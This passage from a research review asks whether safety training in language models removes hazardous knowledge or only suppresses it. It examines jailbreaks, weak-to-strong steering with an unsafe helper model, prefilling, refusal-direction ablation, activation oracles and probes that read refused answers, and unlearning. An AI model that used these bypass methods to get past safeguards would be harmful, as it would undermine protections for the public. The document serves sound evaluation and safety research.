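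Their results also show that recognizing harm still leads to refusal in some models. They pushed each model towards classifying 100 ambiguous prompts as harmful. Llama classified 42 as harmful but refused only about a tenth of those, and answered the rest with a warning. Mistral classified 74 as harmful and Qwen 96, and both refused more than nine in ten of those. So recognition can still trigger refusal even when the directions for the two are nearly unrelated.

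Some jailbreaks also weaken a model's recognition of harm. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) studied 26 types of jailbreak prompt and seven models. Effective prompts lowered the harmfulness signal in most models, but larger drops didn't clearly correspond to more effective attacks. In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues found a similar shift in five models under seven kinds of attack.

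Those attacks rewrite the request, whereas decoding-time jailbreaks leave it unchanged. In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so steering the answer or prefilling its opening cannot change the activations at the end of the request or any signal of harm in them. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that the signal becomes clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, although it appears mainly at formatting tokens that the researchers inserted.

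A model needs little knowledge of a subject to recognise a harmful question about it. It could classify a question about a toxin as harmful from the wording alone, even if it couldn't answer the question.

### What fine-tuning does to an existing ability

To find out whether fine-tuning removes an ability or covers it up, researchers have used small models whose abilities they chose. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained a model to count letters in a string, mostly the letter "a", then fine-tuned it to count "b". In some experiments, every fine-tuning string contained one more "b" than "a", so the model could succeed by counting "a" as before and adding one.

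Fine-tuning seems to have left the old ability largely in place and added what Jain and colleagues call a "wrapper" around it. When fine-tuning had made only small updates to the weights, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons brought back the ability to count "a". Larger updates sometimes altered the underlying calculation too, so a wrapper is common but not guaranteed.

They repeated the test with models that write short children's stories, which they fine-tuned to avoid plot twists. One of these models then put twists in 12% of its stories, the same rate as a control model whose pretraining stories had none. The researchers trained both on stories with twists:

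| Training steps | Fine-tuned to avoid twists | Never saw twists in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The two models behaved alike at the start, but the one that had once written twists recovered them faster. Nearly all the percentages Jain and colleagues report for this experiment are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests each comes from only a few stories. Still, all six of their fine-tuned models were ahead of the control after both 30 and 300 steps.

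Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that developers use in practice. DPO trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred text in each pair more likely relative to the other. The researchers used it to make GPT-2 medium, a small early language model, less toxic (less insulting and obscene). On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

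Before this training, the researchers had found 128 sets of weights, which they call toxic vectors, that make offensive words more likely. DPO left these almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the old and new versions. Many tiny changes elsewhere in the network together shifted the activations, so the model triggered the toxic vectors less strongly. The researchers could make the model toxic again by reactivating the vectors. They conclude that DPO had "bypassed" the ability without removing it.

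The similarity of the weights is weak evidence by itself, since equally small changes had cut the toxicity score by more than half. The successful reactivation is more convincing, because it shows that the old components still worked. But a model can be offensive without accurate information, so this result extends to facts about pathogens only by analogy. The result about plot twists also extends to them only by analogy.

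### Does accurate knowledge lie beneath a refusal?

Attacks get answers because refusals are shallow, but the answers may be wrong. Suppose a model refuses all questions about founding dates, and someone asks when a village choir that appears nowhere in its training data was founded. This refusal may be as shallow as the one for the same question about the World Health Organization, and as easy to remove by steering. The model would then invent a year and state it fluently.

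Measuring KL divergence can't distinguish these cases. A low value at "1948" shows that refusal training left that token's probability roughly unchanged, whether it was 0.95 or 0.001. The automated graders used by Qi et al. and Arditi et al. can't distinguish them either, because they scored answers for harmfulness without checking the facts.

A better test uses questions that the model refuses but that have known answers. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, using WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark of proxy questions about weapons. They removed the four options from each question, asked Llama-3.1-8B the question ten times and Qwen3-8B eight times, and counted the refusals. They also asked the original multiple-choice version, which the models almost never refused.

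Llama chose the correct option about as often for questions it usually refused in open-ended form as for those it never refused. Qwen refused much less often. The analysis of Qwen's activations covers 67 questions that it had refused in open-ended form, and it chose the correct option for 40 of them (about 60%). Allowing for lucky guesses, that corresponds to knowing a little under half of the answers.

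Cancelling the refusal direction left the probability of the correct answer letter almost unchanged. The direction therefore seems to affect whether the model answers, but not to contain the answer.

The multiple-choice format gets past refusals mainly because of the instruction to reply with a single letter. On questions that Llama usually refused, this instruction cut the probability of a typical refusal's first word from about 0.5 to 0.05. The cosine similarity between Llama's activations and the refusal direction also fell, from 0.11 to 0.12 for the open versions of these questions to below 0.04 for the multiple-choice versions, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. In Qwen, this drop in similarity was faint.

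These results are direct evidence that a model can hold correct answers to questions it refuses, but they cover few such questions. Llama refused about 10% of the open-form questions and Qwen about 1%, probably because the benchmark leaves out the most dangerous material. A model can also choose the right option by elimination or from clues in the options' wording.

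## Does the harmful answer come from the large model or from the small one that steers it?

Weak-to-strong steering gets answers out of a large model that refuses, so it is tempting to conclude that the large model knew them all along. But three models shape every word of a steered answer, and the facts may come from the small unsafe model, the helper. The inference rests on three premises:

1. Without steering, the large model refuses a request for hazardous knowledge.
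2. With steering, it gives an answer that contains this knowledge.
3. The knowledge comes from the large model and not from the helper.

If the large model refuses on its own, the steered answer contains real hazardous knowledge, and that knowledge comes from the large model, then refusal training only suppressed the knowledge. The first premise is easy to test by counting refusals. The second is harder to test because someone has to check the facts. The third is the weakest, because steering adds the small model's adjustments to the large model's predictions, so the small model can contribute facts of its own.

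### How a helper can pass on a fact

Suppose the large model never learned when the World Health Organization began and leans towards 1950. The helper picked up the right year during its fine-tuning, and the small safe model doesn't know it. With *α* = 1, the year might come out like this:

| Year | Large model | Helper | Small safe model | Helper ÷ safe | Large × ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
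| 1948 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 46 | 2.30 | 0.97 |
| 1950 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Any other | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The steered answer is correct, although the large model didn't know the year.

Knowledge that both small models express equally cancels out of the ratio, so a helper can pass on only what the small safe model lacks or suppresses. That includes facts from the helper's fine-tuning, and facts from its pretraining that refusal training still suppresses in the safe model at that point in the answer.

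Experiments with harmless material show that steering can carry facts from the small model into the output. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, researchers trained a small Llama 2 model on recent news articles and used it to steer GPT-3.5, whose training data reportedly stopped in September 2021. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about later news rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, even though the small model scored only 37.2% alone. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) describes a related technique that amplifies the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base version. The resulting text reproduced, word for word, facts that the fine-tuning had implanted.

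Zhao and colleagues describe their attack in both ways. They write in their introduction that the arithmetic "transfers harmful knowledge from the small model to the large one", but later write that the attack exploits the knowledge of strong models.

The helper's fine-tuning is an unlikely source for most of the answers. It used only 100 harmful examples, none from the test sets, and so few could hardly supply answers to 520 varied instructions. The helper's pretraining is a more plausible source, because the helper has seven billion parameters and on its own gave some kind of answer to 96.5% of the AdvBench instructions.

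### Comparing the steered answers with the helper's

If the large model merely relayed the helper's answers, their answers should be about equally harmful. Zhao and colleagues measured harmfulness with a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, and with GPT-4, which scored harmfulness from 1 to 5. They reversed the sign of the reward model's score so that disliked answers score higher. The table shows the results for the Llama 2 models on AdvBench and on MaliciousInstruct, the second set of 100 questions.

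| Source of the answers | AdvBench, reward model | AdvBench, GPT-4 | MaliciousInstruct, reward model | MaliciousInstruct, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper, 7 billion parameters | 3.36 | 3.47 | 3.14 | 3.66 |
| Steered model, 13 billion | 3.85 | 3.84 | 4.29 | 4.09 |
| Steered model, 70 billion | 3.90 | 4.07 | 4.30 | 4.22 |

The steered answers score higher than the small model's own in every column, so steering does more than reproduce the small model's answers. But the extra harm doesn't necessarily come from extra knowledge. The 70-billion-parameter model scores only slightly higher than the 13-billion-parameter one on the reward model's scale, even though it presumably contains much more knowledge.

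Another comparison from the same experiments gives more reason to doubt that the scores measure knowledge. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model directly until it stopped refusing. This version needs no helper and should retain nearly everything the original knew. It scored 3.73 on AdvBench, close to the steered model's 3.85, but only 3.47 on MaliciousInstruct, where the steered model scored 4.29. Steering can't extract knowledge that the large model lacks, so unless direct fine-tuning damaged the model's knowledge, the difference came from the helper or from the tone of the answers. Tone is a plausible cause because a more brazen answer can score higher with the same facts, and Zhao and colleagues set *α* to 1.5, which exaggerates the differences between the unsafe and safe small models.

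Neither score measures whether an answer is correct. GPT-4 was instructed to rate how far each answer broke Meta's usage policy. In Zhao and colleagues' printed example about tax fraud, the helper's answer got 4 and the steered 70-billion-parameter model's got 5. The higher-scoring answer explains that people commit tax fraud by filing a false return or not filing one, which is common knowledge. The scores also track human judgment only moderately. Crowdworkers rated the harmfulness of 100 answers, and their ratings correlated at 0.43 with the reward model's scores and 0.47 with GPT-4's. Either score therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the human ratings, though Zhao and colleagues call the correlation strong.

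Zhao and colleagues also compared the wording of the helper's answers and the steered 70-billion-parameter model's answers using BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was about 0.16 on AdvBench. Translation researchers generally take a score above 0.3 as a sign of reasonable similarity, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that the large model doesn't simply copy. However, a measure of similarity in meaning gave 0.79 on the same answers and 0.86 on MaliciousInstruct. Different wording with similar meaning is what one would expect if the large model paraphrased the helper, but also if the two models had learned the same facts independently. Zhao and colleagues don't report how similar the answers of two unconnected models are, which one would need to know to interpret the figures.

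A small contribution from the large model may also be enough to produce a low BLEU score. In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) used the same arithmetic to improve small chat models. In the answer they examined, the combined probabilities were close to the small model's at most tokens but very different at a few. Changing one word near the beginning can change the rest of an answer, even if the small model chooses nearly all the words that follow.

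The best evidence against copying is that the helper's influence fades as the answer gets longer, with the steering ratio approaching 1. But Zhao and colleagues measured this convergence on text generated by the unsafe model, which differs from the text of a steered answer. They also averaged over 500 answers at each position, where most answers have an ordinary word and only a few have a fact. If the divergence is 0.02 in 98 answers out of 100 and 3 in the other two, the average is 0.08, which looks like convergence even though both facts may have come from the helper. Measuring the ratio at the words that carry facts would be more informative.

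### Whether the answers contain real knowledge

Other jailbreaks have the same scoring problem. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared several automatic graders with human labels on 1,361 answers, scored from 0 to 1. Searching for refusal phrases, the method behind most published success rates for steering, overrated answers by 0.48 on average. The GPT-4 grading method that Zhao and colleagues later followed overrated them by 0.21, and its ranking of attacks by effectiveness had a correlation of only 0.16 with the human ranking.

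Souly and colleagues proposed a grader of their own, StrongREJECT, which computes

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1, so a vague or incoherent answer scores close to zero even if the model didn't refuse. This grader's average error was 0.01, and its ranking of attacks had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ranking. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six graders and reported that the choice of grader could change conclusions about an attack, and that StrongREJECT was among those that agreed best with people.

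A convincing but false answer can score well under the StrongREJECT instructions, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints. They tell the grader to mention an answer's errors when explaining its reasoning, but neither rating measures accuracy, and the grader should choose the higher rating when in doubt. A model that invented an exact founding year for an obscure village choir could get full marks. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) proposes a separate category for incorrect answers and checks each answer against a reference. Because the references come from language models, this method is least reliable for rare knowledge.

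The test questions are another difficulty. Souly and colleagues point out that 24 of AdvBench's 520 prompts ask how to make a bomb, and that MaliciousInstruct includes a question about cannabis edibles that GPT-4 readily answers. They chose their own questions so that a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour, which makes answers easy to grade and safe to publish. But the small model may be able to answer such questions as well as the large one, in which case we can't tell from a correct answer which model supplied it.

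### Tests with harmless questions

Mitchell and colleagues designed their version of the arithmetic, emulated fine-tuning, to separate what models learn in pretraining from what they learn afterwards. They applied the change that fine-tuning made to a small model to a large base model, and did the same with the sizes reversed. A larger base model mostly improved factual accuracy, while fine-tuning at a larger scale mostly made answers more helpful. On average, combining a large base model with a small chat model closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large chat models.

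That average covers three model families and two sets of 256 prompts. The figure is approximate because GPT-4 did the fact-checking. On a sample of 100 answers, GPT-4 and human checkers agreed on only 61% about whether the answer contained an error. The researchers closely reviewed 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

The results in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* are more reliable because its tests have known answers. The table compares a tuned 7-billion-parameter helper, the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that it steers, and a directly tuned version of the large model. The last column shows what share of the gap between the helper and the directly tuned model was closed by steering.

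| Test | Helper | Steered large model | Directly tuned large model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 55.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% | 95% |
| School mathematics | 40.6% | 53.9% | 67.9% | 49% |
| Programming | 68.9% | 70.7% | 89.2% | 9% |

Of the three tasks, trivia is the closest to recalling hazardous facts, and on trivia the steered model did almost as well as the directly tuned one. The large model must have contributed much that the small one lacked. In programming the large model contributed little, but the directly tuned version had extra training on code, so the steered model may have fallen short partly because the large model never had the knowledge.

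The 13-billion-parameter model did worse on trivia when steered than when tuned directly, scoring 55.9% rather than 59.5%. The steered score was practically the same as the helper's. Steering can therefore bring a model down to the helper's level even when the model could answer more questions correctly.

These results make it likely that a large model supplies many of the facts in a steered answer, but they don't establish whether this holds for hazardous knowledge. The large models were base models with no refusals to overcome, and the helpers had been trained to answer trivia or write code, not to comply with harmful requests. A helper may also contribute an approach to solving problems more than facts. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025), steering by a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model gave a 32-billion-parameter model a relative gain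 of 21.5% on mathematics, science and programming tests.

### The accuracy an attack can cost

Attacks can also make a model less accurate, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the knowledge is missing. Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. Since there were no refusals to bypass, any change in its answers had to be a side effect. The jailbreaks that worked best against refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse.

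Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss a name and a formula:

jailbreak tax = (accuracy before − accuracy under attack) / accuracy before

The tax is the fraction of the original model's accuracy that is lost under attack, so a fall from 80% to 60% is a tax of 25%. Accuracy under attack counts only the questions that the attacked model answers. To measure the tax, the researchers took models whose accuracy they knew, made them refuse questions about biology or mathematics, and ran eight kinds of attack on them. One attack cut accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. Others, including fine-tuning the refusals away, barely reduced it. The refusals therefore had not destroyed the models' ability, and the larger losses came from the attacks themselves.

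Larger Llama models didn't have a lower jailbreak tax in these experiments. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five benchmarks and found that more capable models lost less accuracy. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning at maximum effort, lost 7.7%. Jailbreaks reduced recall less than reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 12.0% on WMDP's biology questions and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Most of these attacks disguise the question, and weaker models often misread it.

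Steering doesn't change the question, so it avoids that loss, but the ratio between two small models can distort the large model's probabilities in other ways. Neither team measured the tax from steering. The proxy-tuning results allow a rough estimate, with the directly tuned model as the baseline. By that measure, the tax was 0.6% on trivia and 21% on mathematics for the 70-billion-parameter model, and 6% on trivia for the 13-billion-parameter model.

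### A cleaner test

A better experiment would use questions with known answers and compare three scores. For example, a quiz could ask 100 open-ended questions about when organisations were founded. The helper might get 40% right by itself, and a version of the large model without refusal training might get 75%. The safety-trained version might refuse every question until the helper steers it.

If the steered model then scores 70%, at least 30 of its correct answers are to questions the helper got wrong. Most of the large model's knowledge has survived refusal training, and steering has recovered it.

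A score of 42% would be much harder to interpret. The helper may have supplied nearly all the answers, whether or not the large model still knows them, or the large model may have supplied many of them while steering caused it to get the rest wrong. Comparing the answers question by question can distinguish these possibilities. The table's first two columns describe what the helper and the unrestricted large model can answer on their own, and the others give the number of questions the steered model gets right.

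| Who knows the answer | Questions | Steered score of 70% | 42%, mostly from the helper | 42%, with damage from steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 37 | 35 | 37 | 21 |
| Only the large model | 38 | 34 | 2 | 20 |
| Only the helper | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Neither | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Twenty correct answers in the row for questions that only the large model can answer would be good evidence that the knowledge survived, despite the low total. Two correct answers would not show whether the knowledge was gone or the helper had overridden it. Fine-tuning the large model directly to stop refusing, on examples unrelated to founding dates, could then help to decide. If its score rose to 75%, the knowledge was there and steering had failed to bring it out.

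Even a score of 70% leaves some doubt about which model supplied the answer, because two models that each slightly favour the right year can reach that score together. Using a helper whose pretraining text contained nothing about the subject would remove this doubt. Emulated disalignment, the attack by Zhou and colleagues, does not solve the problem, because the base model it uses may supply the knowledge.

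No one appears to have published this comparison for WMDP. Nikolić and colleagues came closest. They measured the unrestricted accuracy of three Llama 3.1 models on 1,000 WMDP biology questions, which was 69.5% with 8 billion parameters, 79.2% with 70 billion and 82.8% with 405 billion, but none of their attacks used a helper. If the 8-billion model steered the 70-billion one, a score that came entirely from the helper would differ by less than ten percentage points from one that came entirely from the large model, compared with 35 in the invented quiz. Most of the evidence would therefore have to come from comparing the answers question by question.

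WMDP's multiple-choice format is another obstacle. Epifantsev and colleagues found that models almost never refuse its questions, so steering would have few refusals to overcome. Researchers could remove the options and grade free answers against the correct one, or train a model to refuse the questions, as Nikolić and colleagues did. They would also need an unrestricted version of the large model for comparison. Nikolić and colleagues propose that leading developers give researchers access to such versions, which would allow tests on knowledge that the models actually refuse to share.

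## Can withheld answers be read inside a model while it refuses?

A steered answer may contain facts from the small model that does the steering. Researchers can avoid this problem by looking for the withheld answer in the refusing model's own activations. They have found traces of it there, but most are too crude to count as an answer.

### The logit lens

A token's activations include its hidden state, a running total to which each layer adds something. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by its output matrix, which turns it into one logit per token in the vocabulary. The logit lens does this early:

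1. Run the model on a text and save the hidden state at one token after a middle layer, such as layer 20 of 40.
2. Rescale it as the model would after its last layer, and multiply it by the output matrix.
3. Sort the resulting scores and read off the top tokens.

Suppose a model has learned to answer every question about founding dates with "unknown". If the lens shows "1948" at layer 30 and "unknown" at layer 40, the model probably retrieved the date and then replaced it.

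*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two early open-weight model families. This may be because features are represented differently from layer to layer, while the output matrix fits only the last layer. The paper proposes the tuned lens, which trains a small correction for each layer.

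A second limitation, which matters more for refusals, is that the lens shows candidates only for the next token. When a model is about to begin its answer, those candidates are words like "Sorry" and "Sure", and the model may not have computed "1948" yet. If the lens doesn't show the date at that point, the model may still have it stored. Researchers have also used the lens on models after unlearning, with multiple-choice questions whose answer is a single letter and can therefore be the next token.

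### Starting an answer from an early layer

Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, used the same shortcut to generate text. They took 169 AdvBench requests that Llama 2 13B had refused and 157 that Vicuna 13B had refused. They generated the first token of each new answer by sending the hidden state from one of layers 1 to 5 straight to the output, then used the whole model to generate the rest. Human raters found more harmful answers than before, especially from Vicuna, but also more uninformative ones. The raters' agreement was only 0.324, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

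In the final version of the paper, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested later layers of Llama 2 13B on 100 requests reworded to sound less harmful. The model started to answer 39% of them without any intervention and 56% with it. But the 56% includes every request for which any of about a dozen layers after the thirteenth worked, so the intervention had many more attempts than the baseline. The best single layer reached about 40%, practically the same as with no intervention. Responses that merely showed willingness to help also counted as answers.

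Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that harmful information is often still present in early layers when the model's output is safe. The experiment gives only weak support for this, because the full network generated everything after the first token. Replacing the first token is much like a one-token prefill. Since refusals depend so heavily on their opening words, the replacement could elicit the answer even if the early layers contained nothing about it. Comparing these results with answers that start from a random token would help settle the question.

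### Predicting refused numbers with linear probes

A linear probe is a simple predictor that researchers train on hidden states. It multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a weight and adds up the results:

prediction = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

Training finds the weights that best fit a set of known examples, with a penalty for large weights to limit memorisation. Such a simple formula can't compute much by itself, so if it predicts well on new examples, the hidden states probably contain the information in an accessible form.

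In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) used probes to predict what three chat models (Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 2B and Yi-6B-Chat) would say when jailbroken. The questions all had numerical answers, such as the average IQ in a country, the divorce rate in an occupation or the net worth of a political leader. On average, the models refused 63% of the questions.

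The researchers first used two jailbreak prompts to get numbers from the models. They then gave each model a harmless sentence, "This document describes", followed by the name of the country, occupation or person, and saved the hidden states at the last token. They trained probes to predict the jailbroken number from those states. For the larger Gemma model, the correlation between the predictions and the jailbroken answers was around 0.7 for most quantities and above 0.9 for some. For a country's average IQ, it exceeded 0.8 in all three models. These correlations come from the best layer for each quantity, so they are somewhat inflated.

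Shrivastava and Holtzman also trained probes on base models, which answered without a jailbreak, and applied them unchanged to the chat versions. For countries and many occupations, these probes predicted the chat models' jailbroken answers about as well as probes trained on the chat models themselves. They often did much worse for political leaders and invented people. Where a base-model probe still works on the chat model, post-training has left the part of the representation it uses largely unchanged.

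The probes predict what a model will say, which may not be true. Many of the quantities have no reliable true value, and Shrivastava and Holtzman do not claim that the answers are correct. A probe may also need only a general impression of the subject. If the hidden state for "Norway" encodes that the country is rich, that alone would help predict life expectancy, infant mortality and whatever the model says about IQ. The poorer results for political leaders fit this explanation, since a leader's height or number of children is hard to guess from a general impression.

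Even a high correlation leaves large errors. At a correlation of 0.8, the typical error is 0.6 times the standard deviation of the answers. If the founding years of a set of organisations had a standard deviation of 40 years, the probe would typically miss by about 24 years, which is useless to someone who needs the exact year, such as 1948 for the World Health Organization.

### Survey answers behind a refusal

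Opinion surveys offer a harmless test with an outside standard for comparison. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models 864 survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. Twenty-nine of the questions covered topics that safety training often targets, such as domestic violence and religious tolerance.

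When a model refused, the researchers took the logits for its first token and kept only those for the permitted answers, such as 1 to 4. They turned these into probabilities, calculated the average answer and compared it with the average in the human survey:

score = 1 − |model's answer − human average| / width of the scale

On the sensitive questions, answers read from the refusing models' logits scored 0.718, while answers that models gave freely scored 0.690. On a scale from 1 to 4, the withheld answers missed the human average by 0.85 points and the freely given ones by 0.93. The withheld answers were slightly more accurate, but neither set was very close.

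The gap might exist because an average over several options is often closer to a survey average than a single chosen option is. But then the 788 moderately sensitive questions should also show a gap, and they didn't. Or the models may have refused the questions they would have answered best. On a broader set of 222 sensitive questions, the difference in average scores disappeared.

The logits are also unreliable for single questions, because relabelling the options changes them. Zahraei and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only about large groups of questions. They also removed the refusal direction during generation, and the model then gave the answer its logits had favoured. This is good evidence that some refusals hide an answer that is already available, although opinions on a four-point scale are much simpler than technical knowledge.

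### Activation oracles

Probes return a number or a category, while an activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. They inserted activations from the original model into the copy at placeholder tokens, then asked a question such as "Is this statement true?" Training used about a million examples, including some that required the oracle to predict the text before or after a set of activations.

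Oracles can recover some information that doesn't appear in the input. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the favourite foods, sports and other details of 100 invented people, then collected activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. The oracles for three open-weight models gave the right detail about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained copies. The fine-tuned models were right more than 80% of the time when asked directly, so the oracles missed most of the details the models could give.

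*Can Activation Oracles Bypass Safety Training?*, a 2026 experiment, tested an oracle of this kind on Qwen3-8B with 100 harmful requests. It scored responses with a modified version of StrongREJECT, which rates how specific and convincing an answer is. The scores below are percentages of the maximum.

| What produced the response | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked normally | 1.9 |
| The oracle, given the request as ordinary text | 12.7 |
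| The oracle, given activations from the request (best token) | 37.5 |
| The oracle, given activations from confirmed refusals (best token) | 36.6 |

The experiment's write-up gives two possible explanations. The oracle may be decoding harmful content that Qwen3-8B had represented internally before refusing. Alternatively, the activations may work as a jailbreak because they present the request in a form that refusal training never covered, in which case the oracle would reconstruct the request and answer it from its own knowledge.

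The result from confirmed refusals is the main evidence for decoding, because those activations came from Qwen3-8B's responses rather than the request. But the high score came from a single token, just after the model finished reasoning and before it began writing the refusal. A token's activations contain information about everything before it, so the oracle could still have recovered the request from there. Asking the oracle a different question gave a score of about 0.5 at the same token. The grader also made mistakes, and once gave full marks to a reply about the wrong subject.

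An experiment with invented facts shows why the second explanation is plausible. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two earlier methods for putting activations into words, both of which use a second model to read the activations. When only the model under study had learned facts about invented people, the reader's accuracy was zero. When only the reader had learned them, its accuracy was between 12% and 50%.

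The oracle is Qwen3-8B with a small set of added weights, which were not trained to supply answers to harmful requests. If its answers are correct, the knowledge was almost certainly in Qwen3-8B's own weights under either explanation, which points to suppression rather than removal. But the experiment didn't check the answers' accuracy, so it is unclear how much real knowledge they contain. It is also unclear whether the model works out an answer while it refuses.

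### Decodable and usable information

Information is decodable if some predictor can recover it from a model's activations. That doesn't mean the model uses the information, or that the information is precise enough to help a person.

*SafeDepth* (2026) illustrates the first gap. A probe at layer 16 of a model distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.946, meaning it would score a random harmful request above a random harmless one 94.6% of the time (guessing gives 50%). Yet skipping a single later layer could turn a refusal into a harmful answer, so a clear signal in the middle of a network may have little effect on its output.

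Shrivastava and Holtzman tested whether models use the refused information. They asked jailbroken models to compare up to 15,000 pairs, such as which of two occupations has the higher average IQ, and built a ranking from the answers. For IQ and the percentage of women in an occupation, the larger Gemma model's rankings correlated above 0.7 with the probes' predictions. This suggests that the rankings and predictions share a source, but a correlation can't show that the model uses the signal the probe reads. Gemma had also refused to give the percentage of women for only 10% of occupations, so most of that information was never withheld. A stronger test would be to change the hidden state along the probe's direction and check whether the model's answer changes.

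The second gap is easy to miss when a probe scores well. Howard and colleagues trained a probe to sort harmful requests into ten categories, such as harassment. It reached an AUROC of 0.937, but only 0.497, about chance, when they shuffled the labels, so it had found a real pattern. But the person asking already knows the category of their request, so this result doesn't show that a probe can read the withheld answer.

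Different controls deal with different doubts about a reading:

| Doubt | Control |
|---|---|
| The probe fits chance patterns | Shuffle the labels, retrain it and check that it falls to guessing |
| The information comes from the wording of the request | Give the reader the text without the activations |
| The reader supplies the answer | Use a reader that never learned the facts |
| The model doesn't use the signal | Change the signal and see whether the output changes |
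| The signal is too coarse | Score exact answers against known facts |

The control in the second row can change how to interpret a good result. On six sets of simple factual questions, one of the methods tested by Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues averaged 64% with Llama 3.1 8B, and the same model averaged 64% when it received only the text.

Censored models let researchers check exact facts. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied two Qwen3 models that often refuse or give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answer correctly. They compiled over 1,500 facts for 90 questions. Probes trained on unrelated true and false statements detected the models' false answers well. But knowing that an answer is false doesn't reveal the true one, so to recover the facts, the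 researchers had to get the models to write them, for instance by prefilling the answer or dropping the usual chat formatting.

Repeated readings can reduce random errors. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) had oracles guess a secret word that a model had learned to hide. Single guesses were right 46.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.3% when the researchers kept only the cases where at least eight of ten guesses agreed, but this excluded four-fifths of the cases. Agreement also doesn't show that an answer came from the model being read, because an oracle that relies on its own knowledge can give the same answer ten times.

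Failing to read an answer from a model's activations is also only weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words, and reports that fine-tuning can leave oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

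## What does unlearning do to hazardous knowledge?

Refusal training leaves most of what a model learned in pretraining in its weights, including at least some correct answers to questions it refuses. The main alternative for a model that already exists is unlearning, which is further training that aims to make the model lose chosen knowledge and keep everything else. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) presents unlearning as a response to how easily jailbreaks and fine-tuning get past refusals. When Li and colleagues released WMDP in 2024, they wrote that existing safeguards only teach a model to suppress hazardous knowledge or refuse to share it, while unlearning removes the knowledge "altogether". Researchers who have since looked inside unlearned models have mostly found that the knowledge was closer to being suppressed than removed.

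### What the methods train for

An unlearning method needs two collections of text. The forget set contains the knowledge the model should lose, and the retain set contains knowledge it should keep. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) notes that WMDP comes with one of each for biology and for cybersecurity. If the goal were to make a model forget when the World Health Organization began, the forget set might contain histories of the organisation and the retain set might contain articles about everything else. The retain set matters because it is easy to make a model forget something by damaging its abilities in general.

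Gradient ascent is the simplest method. Ordinary training makes text more probable, and gradient ascent makes the forget set less probable, usually while ordinary training continues on the retain set. It minimises the average of

log *P*(*x*) − *λ* × log *P*(*r*)

where *x* is a text from the forget set, *r* is a text from the retain set, and *λ* sets how much the retain set counts.

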